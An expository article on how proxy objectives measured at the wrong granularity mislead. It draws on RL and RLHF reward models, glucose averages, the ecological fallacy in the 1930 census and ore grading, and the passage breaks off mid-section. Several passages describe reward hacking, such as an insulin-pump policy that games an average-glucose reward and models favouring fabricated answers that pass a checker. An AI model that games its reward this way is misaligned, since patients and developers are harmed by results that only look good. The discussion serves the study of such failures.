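# Proxy objectives computed at the wrong granularity and the errors they produce

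## Units, averages and proxies

A proxy objective is a quantity that people measure, reward or optimise because the target, the thing they care about, is too slow or expensive to measure directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and AI developers use ratings of replies as a proxy for helpfulness. Each value of a proxy describes some unit, such as a word, a reply, a conversation or a person, and the target often has a different unit. A granularity mismatch is a difference between proxy and target in the unit or the length of time that one value covers. It can mislead even when every measurement is accurate.

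Many proxies in machine learning are rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. The rewards along a trajectory add up to the return, usually with later rewards counting for less:

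$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn the reward from people. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. The language model then plays the part of the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write its objective as

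$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets its size. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

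### The four parts of an objective

Every proxy objective has a quantity, a unit, a time window and an aggregation rule. The aggregation rule combines values for small units into one value for a larger unit, for instance by taking their sum, mean or minimum, or by counting how many pass a threshold. In learning from human feedback, the quantity is approval, the unit is one reply, the window ends when the rater chooses, and the rule is an average over prompts. Arguments about whether an objective is good tend to be about the quantity. A granularity mismatch is a problem with the unit, window or aggregation rule, and it can occur even when the quantity is exactly right.

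The aggregation rule is the easiest of these to overlook, since reinforcement learning nearly always uses the discounted sum. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft under different aggregation rules, keeping the rewards fixed. With the sum, the lander learned a smooth descent. With the maximum, which scores a flight by its single best (discounted) moment, it thrust hard and flew erratically, at a higher risk of crashing. With the minimum, it descended cautiously. With the sum minus the variance of the rewards, it stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing or crashing would have brought one large reward or penalty and so increased the variance.

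Average blood glucose can be within the target range even when every reading is outside it. Suppose a person with diabetes spends half the day at 40 mg/dL and the other half at 200. The average is 120, which is within the range of 70 to 180 that the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) uses for most adults. But 200 is too high, and 40 is far below 54, the level at which the brain begins to run short of glucose and the patient needs immediate treatment.

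Clinics face this problem routinely because their main test is an average. HbA1c, which measures the glucose bound to haemoglobin in red blood cells, reflects mean glucose over roughly two to three months. The Association states that it does not measure variability or low glucose. The Association's conversion table equates a mean of 126 mg/dL with an HbA1c of about 6 percent. The goal for many adults is below 7 percent, so the patient in the example would meet it comfortably.

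A sensor worn on the body allows other rules. The quantity stays the same, and so can the readings:

| Aggregation rule | Result for the patient at 40 and 200 | Goal for most adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 120 mg/dL | No standard goal |
| Spread (standard deviation divided by mean) | 67% | 36% or less |
| Share of time between 70 and 180 | 0% | Over 70% |
| Share of time below 54 | 50% | Under 1% |

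This pattern also occurs in real patients, though less neatly. *Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose* reports sensor data from 64 young Ugandans with type 1 diabetes. Their mean glucose was very high, at 257 mg/dL, yet 42 percent of them spent at least 1 percent of their time below 54 mg/dL. A doctor who saw only the mean would have good reason to prescribe more insulin, which would make the lows worse.

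Although a long average misses some targets, it works well for damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, because that damage builds up over years. In a large trial that the Association cites, patients with a mean HbA1c of about 7 percent developed such complications, or saw them worsen, 50 to 76 percent less often than patients at about 9 percent.

### Why the average misleads

The general reason is a fact about curves. Let $x$ be a reading and $f(x)$ whatever follows from it, such as harm or cost. A designer who averages the readings first ends up with $f(\bar{x})$, the consequence of the average reading. The target is usually $\overline{f(x)}$, the average of the consequences. The two are sure to agree, however much the readings vary, only when $f$ is linear, a straight line over the range in question. For a convex curve, one that bends upwards, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of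 the error:

$$f(\bar{x}) \le \overline{f(x)}$$

If the harm from a glucose reading is its squared distance from 120, readings of 40 and 200 each have a harm of $80^2 = 6{,}400$, so the average harm is 6,400. The average reading is 120, where the harm is 0. With a squared distance, the gap between these two figures always equals the variance of the readings, which is lost when only the mean is kept. For a curve that bends downwards, the gap has the opposite sign.

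Biologists call this the fallacy of the average. *Performance in a variable world* gives the example of an animal whose body is at 21°C for twelve hours of night and 31°C for twelve hours of day, an average of 26°C. The curve of its performance against temperature bends downwards, so over the full day it does worse than an animal that stays at 26°C.

When a curve bends upward in some places and downward in others, averaging its inputs first can produce an error of either sign, as *Jensen’s Inequality and the Impact of Short-Term Environmental Variability* points out. Thresholds have the same problem. If a reading under 70 counts as low, then readings of 60, 60, 60 and 120 average 75, which hides three low readings. Readings of 75, 75, 75 and 45 average 67.5, which counts as low even though only one reading is. Anyone who averages before applying the threshold therefore can't correct the result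 by always adjusting it in the same direction, at least without knowing how the readings are spread.

### Coarser, finer, elsewhere

In these examples the proxy is coarser than the target, because one value covers three months and the danger occurs during a single night. A proxy can also be finer than its target, as when a doctor judges a patient's long-term risk of eye disease from one finger-prick after lunch. Or it can be about the right size but in the wrong place, as when eight hours of flawless readings taken while a patient is awake reveal little about the eight hours of sleep that follow. Geostatisticians use the term "support" for the size, shape and placement of the region that a measured value represents.

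When a proxy is computed on smaller units than the goal, errors usually come from how the pieces are combined. Reinforcement learning commonly relies on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies when this is true of a reward computed from the latest step alone. Preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and a further condition called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Roughly, an earlier step may shrink the difference in value between two continuations, by a factor that depends only on that step, but it may never reverse which continuation is better.

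The goal "keep the average near 120" cannot be expressed as a sum of scores for single readings, because which reading is better depends on the other readings. Alone, a reading of 120 is better than a reading of 40. After a reading of 200, a 40 is better because it brings the average to 120, while a 120 would bring it to 160.

Designers use fine units anyway because they help training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that frequent rewards for small pieces speed up learning but may miss the quality of the whole, while rewards for the whole capture that quality but are rare and slow learning down. Changing how units are grouped can matter even if the reward stays the same. *ARCA* (2026) reviews methods that group tokens, the word fragments a language model writes, into larger units for training, and concludes that "the granularity of optimization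 matters as much as the reward definition".

### Noise and wrong quantities

Two other faults look similar from outside. The American Diabetes Association gives three reasons why HbA1c may disagree with a patient's glucose readings: large swings in glucose, an inaccurate meter or sensor, and conditions such as anaemia or pregnancy that affect red blood cells. Large swings cause a granularity mismatch. An inaccurate meter is a measurement error, and the random part of that error shrinks as readings accumulate. Anaemia makes HbA1c the wrong quantity, because the glucose on a patient's haemoglobin no longer tracks the glucose in the blood. A useful test is to imagine a perfect instrument and unlimited data. The random error goes away, and the average of 40 and 200 is still 120. (Another taxonomy, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites,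 sorts faulty rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors.)

These faults are easy to confuse in practice. *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* describes a "masking effect of the mean", in which patients with equal HbA1c have very different daily glucose patterns. In support, it cites a study in which patients with a high "hemoglobin glycation index" had about three times the risk of eye disease and six times the risk of kidney disease. But that index is the difference between a patient's measured HbA1c and the HbA1c predicted from their glucose. It captures differences in how people's haemoglobin picks up glucose, which is a fault in the quantity, so it is weak evidence about what averaging hides. *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c*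 distinguishes between the possibility that HbA1c misses short swings in glucose and the fact that it can differ between people with identical mean glucose.

Correcting a granularity mismatch can also add noise, so the finest available unit isn't necessarily the best one, even when the target is fine-grained. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) concerns language-model agents that carry out long tasks. Its method estimates how good a point in a task is by running the agent from there to the end several times and averaging the final rewards. When the budget allows only a few runs per step, the estimates for individual steps vary widely, so the method scores groups of steps instead.

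### What optimisation adds

A mismatched proxy may work well enough until someone optimises it. Among ordinary patients, HbA1c correlates strongly with time in the target range, and an HbA1c of about 7 percent goes with roughly 70 percent of time in range, because few people swing between glucose levels of 40 and 200 mg/dL. But the correlation reflects how patients and doctors already manage glucose, and an optimiser could find other methods for which it does not hold.

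An insulin pump's software might learn from a reward of minus the distance between the day's average blood glucose and 120 mg/dL. A policy that holds the patient steady at 130 scores −10, while one that swings between 40 and 200 but averages 120 scores 0, so training favours the swings. A steady 120 also scores 0, but if the reward includes even a small penalty per dose and the swings take fewer, larger doses, the swinging policy scores higher than the steady one.

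Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where the proxy reward goes up while the true reward goes down. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues formally defined a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of policies, it gives a strictly higher score to the one that the true reward ranks strictly lower. The pump's reward meets this definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that the existence of such a pair does not show that the policy training produces is harmful, let alone catastrophic. The objection is fair, so the argument also needs an explanation of why training would end up at the bad policy.

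Wang and colleagues argue that a score compresses behaviour, so very different behaviours receive the same number. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score alike. Optimisation then pushes the policy toward whichever is easier to produce. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines the narrower case of a fixed checker that only accepts or rejects answers. It derives conditions under which training updates favour hacked answers over correct answers with the same reward. Once that drift has begun, the reward cannot reverse it, because every accepted answer earns the same amount.

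Greater capability tends to make proxy errors worse. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises two earlier experimental results. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents exploited flawed proxies more effectively, and that past a certain level of capability the true reward dropped sharply. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against a learned reward model eventually lowers the true reward.

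## Group rates and individual facts in the 1930 US census

Before mass surveys became common, social scientists studying individuals often had figures only for places. Election offices published votes by precinct, and the census published percentages by county and state. Researchers correlated one percentage with another across areas and treated the result as a fact about the residents. The sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that this inference can be badly wrong.

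Robinson took the 1930 census figures for the 97 million Americans aged ten or over and computed the same correlations at three levels: across persons, across the 48 states, and across the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau groups the states. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when two variables have no linear relation.)

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | States | Divisions |
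|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, at 9.9 percent against 3.1 percent, so the correlation among persons is positive. Among states it is negative, because immigrants had mostly settled where the native-born were comparatively literate. For race the sign is right but the size is far off. A correlation of 0.946 suggests that race almost determined who could read, when in fact 84 percent of Black Americans could. (In 2011 te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state figures for nativity. The corrected state correlation is −0.46, which is still a reversal.)

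The proxy's unit here is a state or division, the target's unit is a person, and the aggregation rule is a percentage, which is the mean of ones and zeros. The error comes from treating a relation between group averages as if it held between individuals, not from miscounting, and has been called the ecological fallacy since 1958. The idea is older than Robinson's paper. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces it back at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939.

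### Why the totals don't settle it

Robinson's explanation starts from a table with four cells. This is the one for New England, in thousands of people:

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 4 | 240 | 244 |
| Literate | 72 | 6,386 | 6,458 |
| Total | 76 | 6,626 | 6,702 |

The group correlation uses only the totals in the table's margins. For New England, they give a population that is 1.1 percent Black and 3.6 percent illiterate, which is one of the nine points that produce the 0.946. The individual correlation depends on the four inner cells, and the totals leave one of them free, the one the researcher wants to know. If all 76,000 Black residents had been illiterate, along with 168,000 white residents, every total and the group correlation would stay the same, but the facts about individuals would be very different.

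### Robinson's identity

Although the group correlation does not determine the individual one, an exact equation connects them through a third correlation, the one found inside areas. Let $r$ be the correlation among all persons, $r_e$ the correlation among areas (weighted by population), and $r_w$ the average correlation among persons within the same area. Then

$$r_e = k_1 r - k_2 r_w$$

$$k_1 = \frac{1}{\eta_X \eta_Y}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_X \eta_Y}$$

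The $\eta$ terms measure clustering. $\eta_X^2$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that lies between areas. It is 0 if every area has the same percentage of immigrants, and 1 if each area is either all immigrant or all native. $\eta_Y^2$ is the same measure for illiteracy.

The equation follows from splitting the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ into a part between areas and a part within them. Dividing each part by the standard deviations of $X$ and $Y$ gives $r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$, and solving for $r_e$ gives Robinson's form.

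Suppose both $\eta$ terms are 0.4, so that 16 percent of the variance in each variable lies between areas. Then $k_1 = 6.25$ and $k_2 = 5.25$. With Robinson's individual correlation for nativity, $r = 0.118$, the group correlation is $0.74 - 5.25\,r_w$. It is 0.74 if $r_w$ is 0, 0.118 if $r_w$ is also 0.118, and −0.63 if $r_w$ is 0.26. Weak clustering makes both weights large, so a small difference between $r$ and $r_w$ moves the group correlation far from $r$.

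Robinson argued that group correlations are usually larger than individual ones, reasoning that $r_w$ is never larger than $r$ in real data. His own nativity figures are a counterexample, because $r$ is positive and $r_e$ is negative, and the identity can then hold only if $r_w$ is greater than $r$. So immigrants and natives in the same division must have differed more in literacy than immigrants and natives in the country as a whole. That fits the settlement pattern, since immigrants were concentrated in places where almost everyone could read, which narrowed the national gap.

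### Larger zones and redrawn zones

In both rows of Robinson's first table, the correlation gets stronger when states are merged into divisions, a tendency Gehlke and Biehl had noticed in 1934. Robinson explains it by two opposing effects. A merged area is more mixed, which raises $r_w$ and so lowers the group correlation. Merging also weakens the clustering, which raises the weights and so raises the group correlation. Robinson found that the second effect is usually stronger.

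Statistics computed over geographic zones depend on how the zones are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. The scale effect is the change in results when the zones get larger or smaller, as in the step from states to divisions. The zoning effect is the change when the number of zones stays the same but their borders move.

Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor measured the zoning effect in 1979 with data from Iowa. Across the state's 99 counties, the Republican share of the vote had a correlation of 0.35 with the share of residents over 60. They then grouped the counties into six zones in several reasonable ways. The actual congressional districts gave a correlation of 0.27, and a grouping by urban and rural type gave 0.86. When they searched for extreme groupings, they got correlations close to −1 and +1. Someone who chooses the zones can therefore produce almost any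 correlation without changing the county data.

### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled. It is easy to confuse with the ecological fallacy, and a small invented example separates them. Two regions have 1,000 people each. In the North 2 percent of natives and 4 percent of immigrants are illiterate, and in the South 10 percent and 12 percent. Only the settlement pattern varies:

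| Immigrants, North and South | Illiteracy, North and South | All immigrants illiterate | All natives illiterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 150 | 2.4% and 10.3% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| 400 and 100 | 2.8% and 10.2% | 5.6% | 6.8% |

With either pattern, the region with more immigrants has less illiteracy. Concluding from this that immigrants read better than their neighbours is the ecological fallacy, because in each region they read worse. With 200 and 150 immigrants, the pooled individual data also show immigrants reading worse. With 400 and 100, the pooled data show them reading better, which is Simpson's paradox. In Robinson's notation, the ecological fallacy is mistaking $r_e$ for $r$, while Simpson's paradox occurs when $r$ and $r_w$ have opposite signs.

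Here too, redrawing the borders changes both $r_w$ and $r_e$ but not $r$. If two new zones each contained a representative half of the 2,000 people, then in both zones 5.6 percent of immigrants and 6.8 percent of natives would be illiterate, and the paradox would disappear. The right grouping can't be chosen by arithmetic alone, because it depends on whether living in the North or the South has something to do with learning to read.

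### When places affect people

It plainly did in 1930, and the main criticism of what researchers took from Robinson rests on this. Many concluded that they should avoid group data altogether. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes the resulting attitude in epidemiology as a belief that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful than associations among groups.

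In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census using a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal and state characteristics together. They classified people as native white, foreign-born white or Black, and states by whether Jim Crow laws segregated their schools. Illiteracy differed greatly between states even after the model accounted for who lived in them. Allowing for those differences considerably weakened the individual associations that Robinson had treated as the real ones. Illiteracy was higher where the law segregated schools, for both white and Black residents, and the effect was strongest for Black residents.

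Robinson's tables contain a hint of this. In the four divisions he printed in full (New England, Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific), 4.1 percent of Black residents were illiterate. Subtracting the counts for those divisions from the national totals gives a rate of 19.2 percent for the other five, which include the South. The comparison is rough, since people who moved north may have differed from those who stayed, and segregated states also differed from the rest in wealth and other ways. Still, the national correlation of 0.203 between race and illiteracy is a poor guide to what caused the illiteracy or what would have reduced it.

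Subramanian and colleagues describe the opposite error, the individualistic fallacy, as explaining what individuals do from individual data alone when their surroundings also matter. Harvard Medical School reported a commentary on their study by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who gives an example in which both errors are possible. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with a larger Black population. Surveys showed that Black voters were less likely than others to choose him, so white voters must have been more likely to support him in those regions. The regional figures would mislead anyone studying how Black people voted, but they contain information about white voters that a national survey without locations would miss.

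### Bounds

Sometimes the group totals are all there is. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that the totals still rule some possibilities out. If an area has $N$ people, of whom $T$ are illiterate and $g$ belong to a certain group, then the number $n$ of illiterate people in that group must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; T + g - N) \;\le\; n \;\le\; \min(g,\; T)$$

The method works very well for white New Englanders. At least 168,000 and at most 244,000 of them were illiterate, or between 2.5 and 3.7 percent, and the true figure was 3.6 percent. For Black New Englanders, the bounds are 0 and 100 percent. The method is least informative about small minorities, who are often the people a researcher wants to study.

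Computing the bounds for each area and adding them up can narrow the range. With national totals alone, the bounds on Black illiteracy are 0 and 42.2 percent. Treating the four printed divisions separately from the rest lowers the upper bound to 40.4 percent, still far above the true rate of 16.3 percent. Much smaller areas narrow the range more, especially where nearly all the residents belong to one group.

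Getting a single estimate from group totals takes an extra assumption. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, Leo Goodman identified conditions under which a regression across areas is reliable, a few years after Robinson's paper. Roughly, each group's rate must not depend on the group's share of the area's population. When it does, the estimate can be impossible. In the invented example with 200 and 150 immigrants, extending a straight line through the two regions to an area made up entirely of immigrants gives an illiteracy rate of −124 percent. Bounds avoid impossible answers but are often too wide to be useful.

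### Reward models trained on a pool of raters

Developers usually fit a single reward model to many people's comparisons, without identifying who made each choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. The proxy is computed for the whole pool of raters, but the target, at least when a language model is answering someone's question, is what is good for that person.

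Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as hidden context, which is anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

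Invented values show how the majority wins. A positive number means that a user is better off if the reply mentions the grant:

| Users | Share | Value of mentioning the grant | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | −1 | Leave it out |
| Lower-income | 20% | +20 | Mention it |
| All users | 100% | +3.2 on average | 80% say leave it out |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, and for some students it may decide whether they can afford college. But a comparison records only which reply the rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for reward models, converts a score gap $d$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$ that a rater picks the higher-scoring reply. To match a split of 80 to 20, the reward model must score the reply without the grant higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Changing the +20 to +2,000 doesn't change this number.

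Optimisation then amplifies the error. Under the training objective given earlier, which penalises drift from the reference model with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing one reply over the other by $e^{d/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is $4^{10}$, or slightly over a million. If the reference model mentioned the grant half the time, the trained model will almost never mention it to any user. The 80 percent accurately described the pool, but each user was certain in one direction or the other.

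Real raters are less consistent, and they tend to choose more reliably when more is at stake, so the data contain some information about the stakes, though not always enough. Suppose the minority gains 1 from the mention and the majority loses 0.2, which makes mentioning the grant slightly better on average. Suppose also that each user chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by 5. Then minority members pick their preferred reply 99 percent of the time and majority members 73 percent, and the reply without the grant still wins 59 percent of comparisons across the pool. A minority member already at 99 percent can hardly register a greater need. This is another case of averaging a curve, because the choice probability flattens out at high stakes and the average choice therefore underweights them.

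### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and with all pairs compared equally often, a reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others. This ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer reply X to Y and Y to Z, while 40 percent prefer Y to Z and Z to X. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each of the others, for an average of 60. Y wins 40 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, for an average of 70. Y therefore scores higher, although most raters prefer X.

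Without Z on the list, X would have come first. The ranking of two replies thus depends on which other replies the developer happened to include, much as the Iowa correlations depended on the borders. Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 percent falsely report that they prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 40 and X wins.

A better algorithm can't fully solve the problem with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, because populations with different averages can produce identical comparisons, just as different sets of individual records can produce identical census margins.

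Gölz and colleagues measure how much can be lost by comparing the trained policy's average utility with the best achievable average, in the worst case over possible populations. Let $s$ be the sharpness of users' choices, which was 5 in the example above. For large $s$, no method that gets one anonymous comparison per user can guarantee more than about $2/s$ of the best average. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to hold up in comparisons against any rival policy, reaches this limit. The usual form of learning from human feedback guarantees at most about $1/s$ even with no limit on drift from the reference model, and with such a limit its worst case gets exponentially worse as $s$ grows. These populations are built to be difficult, so the results do not describe a typical chatbot. They show that some of the loss comes from the data and some from the aggregation rule,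 and that only the loss from the aggregation rule can be avoided without asking people for more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect of pooling in a real dataset, where some raters had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not indicate which criterion a rater had used. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful reply higher 3.7 percent of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher 25.1 percent of the time.

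Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply, with a wider spread when there is more disagreement. Penalising replies with a wide spread cut the rate to 13.4 percent in one version, with 66.2 percent accuracy on helpfulness, two points below the ordinary pooled model. This caution suits jailbreaks, but it would not obviously help the student who needs the Pell Grant, because a reply that matters greatly to a few people also has a wide spread.

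### Smaller groups are still groups

An obvious response is to split the pool by age, gender or education. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using about 112,000 judgements by 5,002 annotators of whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator. They added layers shared by everyone in a demographic group and, as a control, did the same with random groups of the same sizes. The real groups did not significantly improve on the baseline or the random groups. For example, the scores for women were 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

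That baseline already had each annotator's past judgements, so the result leaves open whether demographics help when nothing else is known. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Training a language model with annotators' demographics improved its predictions about those annotators, but training it with an identification number for each annotator helped much more. Neither helped with annotators the model had never seen. The gains from demographics had come mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, because that combination worked as an identification number. Groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group does little to predict that person's judgements.

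Recent tests suggest that reward models still often misjudge what an individual user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of replies in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other ignores them. Without access to the user's profile, the best reward model tested picked the right reply 75.94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That score may overstate how well the model judges individual needs. Human judges also rated the rejected replies somewhat lower for general quality, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness against 4.9 or more for the chosen ones, so a model could get some pairs right without knowing anything about the user. The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the replies.

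Scores are lower on PRISM, a dataset that links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their profiles and stated values, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM ratings correctly predicted 64 percent of the choices of people outside its training data. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 65 percent for a reward model designed to adapt to each user. The two used different test procedures, so the one-point gap means little, but accuracy is clearly still far from 100 percent even with personalisation. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since people are not perfectly consistent.

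### Keeping the disagreement

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes two ways to make the unit finer. One is to train a separate reward model for each segment of the population. The other is to give each user a personal weighting of shared reward components, estimated from a handful of their choices, which is closer to the target but has very little data per person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to identify anyone by training a set of reward functions so that, for any two replies, the share of functions preferring one equals the share of annotators who do. In the Pell Grant case, one function in five would favour mentioning the grant. This preserves the minority's view but doesn't determine which function to use for the student who is asking.

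Better data may matter more than a better model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that standard ways of collecting preferences can fail to learn some preferences at all, and offers a new dataset designed to include them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a cheaper process in which AI simulators supply most of the ratings, but less accurately for some people than for others. Its method directs the limited human ratings to where they add most to a measure of welfare. When the method gave priority to a designated group and to poorly represented people, human ratings for 20 percent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in average predictive performance between training on simulated ratings alone and training on true ones.

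The individual is still not the right unit for every decision. A developer choosing one default reply for everybody needs some way to combine preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The admissions chatbot, however, can simply ask whether the student needs financial aid.

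## Judging ore blocks from drill cores

Robinson's percentages covered whole states when the question was about individuals. Mining companies have the opposite problem, because each of their measurements covers too little. A drill brings up a core of rock a few centimetres across, and a laboratory measures its grade, the share of metal in it. But the company mines the deposit in blocks, which may weigh thousands of tonnes, and must decide whether to send each one to the mill or the waste heap. The proxy's unit is a core and the target's unit is a block. The aggregation rule is the mean, since a block's grade is the average grade of the rock in it.

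In the 1950s the South African mining engineer Danie Krige urged his colleagues to predict block grades by regression instead of assuming that each block had the same grade as its cores. The French mathematician Georges Matheron developed the idea into a general theory in the 1960s and named its main method kriging. The theory became the field of geostatistics. Statisticians now use the term "change of support" for any inference about units of one size or shape from data on units of another.

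Support covers shape and orientation as well as size. Gotway Crawford and Young, in *Change of support*, define the value of a block $B$ as the average of the values $Z(s)$ at all the points $s$ inside it:

$$Z(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\int_B Z(s)\,ds$$

Here $|B|$ is the block's volume. If the block consists of a finite number of equal pieces, $Z(B)$ is their ordinary mean. Two blocks can have the same volume and still differ in support. Pieces of a long, thin block lie further apart than pieces of a cube, so they usually resemble each other less, and the averages of thin blocks vary less from one block to the next. (Geographers meet the same dependence on size and shape as the modifiable areal unit problem.)

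Gotway Crawford and Young stress that averaging creates a new variable. The new variable has the same overall mean as the original, but a smaller variance, a more symmetric distribution and a different correlation between neighbours. Each of these changes can mislead someone who applies what they know about cores to blocks.

### One cut-off for cores and blocks

Suppose that core grades follow a bell curve, scaled so that the deposit's mean is 0 and the standard deviation of core grades is 1. Each block consists of 25 core-sized pieces, and the grades of any two pieces in the same block have a correlation of 0.3.

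The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are 25 variances of 1 and 25 × 24 = 600 covariances of 0.3. Turning the sum into a mean divides the total by $25^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Z(B) = \frac{25 + 600 \times 0.3}{25^2} = 0.3 + \frac{0.7}{25} = 0.328$$

The standard deviation of blocks is the square root of this, 0.573. The remaining 0.672 of the original variance lies between pieces of the same block. Krige's additivity relation, which appears in the spatial statistics handbook of INSEE, the French statistics office, splits the total variance into these two parts, between blocks and within them. Robinson's identity uses the same split, and its $\eta^2$, the share of variance between areas, would here be 0.328.

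The correlation between pieces affects the block variance more than the number of pieces does. With 25 pieces, the block variance would be 1/25 (0.04) if the pieces were independent and 1 if they were identical, in which case a core would have the same grade as its block. A real block contains millions of core-sized pieces, so the second term is close to zero and the variance almost equals the average correlation between two points in the block.

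Suppose mining is profitable only above a cut-off one unit above the mean. Then 15.9 percent of cores pass. For blocks, the same cut-off is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so only 4.0 percent pass. A company that assumed the two shares were equal would expect almost four times as many profitable blocks as there are, even if its laboratory made no errors and its cores came from every part of the deposit. If the cut-off were one unit below the mean, the company would underestimate the number of profitable blocks, because 84.1 percent of cores would pass but 96.0 percent of blocks would.

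If grades follow a bell curve, half of the cores and half of the blocks are above a cut-off set at the mean, so the cores give the right share of blocks. Many deposits are more lopsided. For example, if one core in ten from a gold deposit contains 10 grams per tonne and the rest contain none, the mean is 1 gram per tonne and only 10 percent of cores are above it. A block with 25 independent pieces is above the mean when at least three of them contain gold, which happens in 46 percent of blocks. Averaging makes the distribution more symmetric, which is enough to change the share that passes.

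The correlation between neighbours changes too. If pieces in two adjacent blocks of the bell-curve deposit have a correlation of 0.2, the covariance between the two block averages is also 0.2. But each average has a variance of only 0.328, so the averages have a correlation of 0.2/0.328, or 0.61. Averaging removes much of the local variation but keeps the variation that neighbours share. An engineer who looked only at block averages would think that grades change much more smoothly across the deposit than they do.

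### Choosing blocks by a core

A single core is a small sample of its block, and a good reading is partly a fact about the block and partly a fact about the exact spot where the drill went in. To separate the two, regression uses the covariance between core and block. The core is one of the 25 pieces, so it contributes its own variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with each of the other 24:

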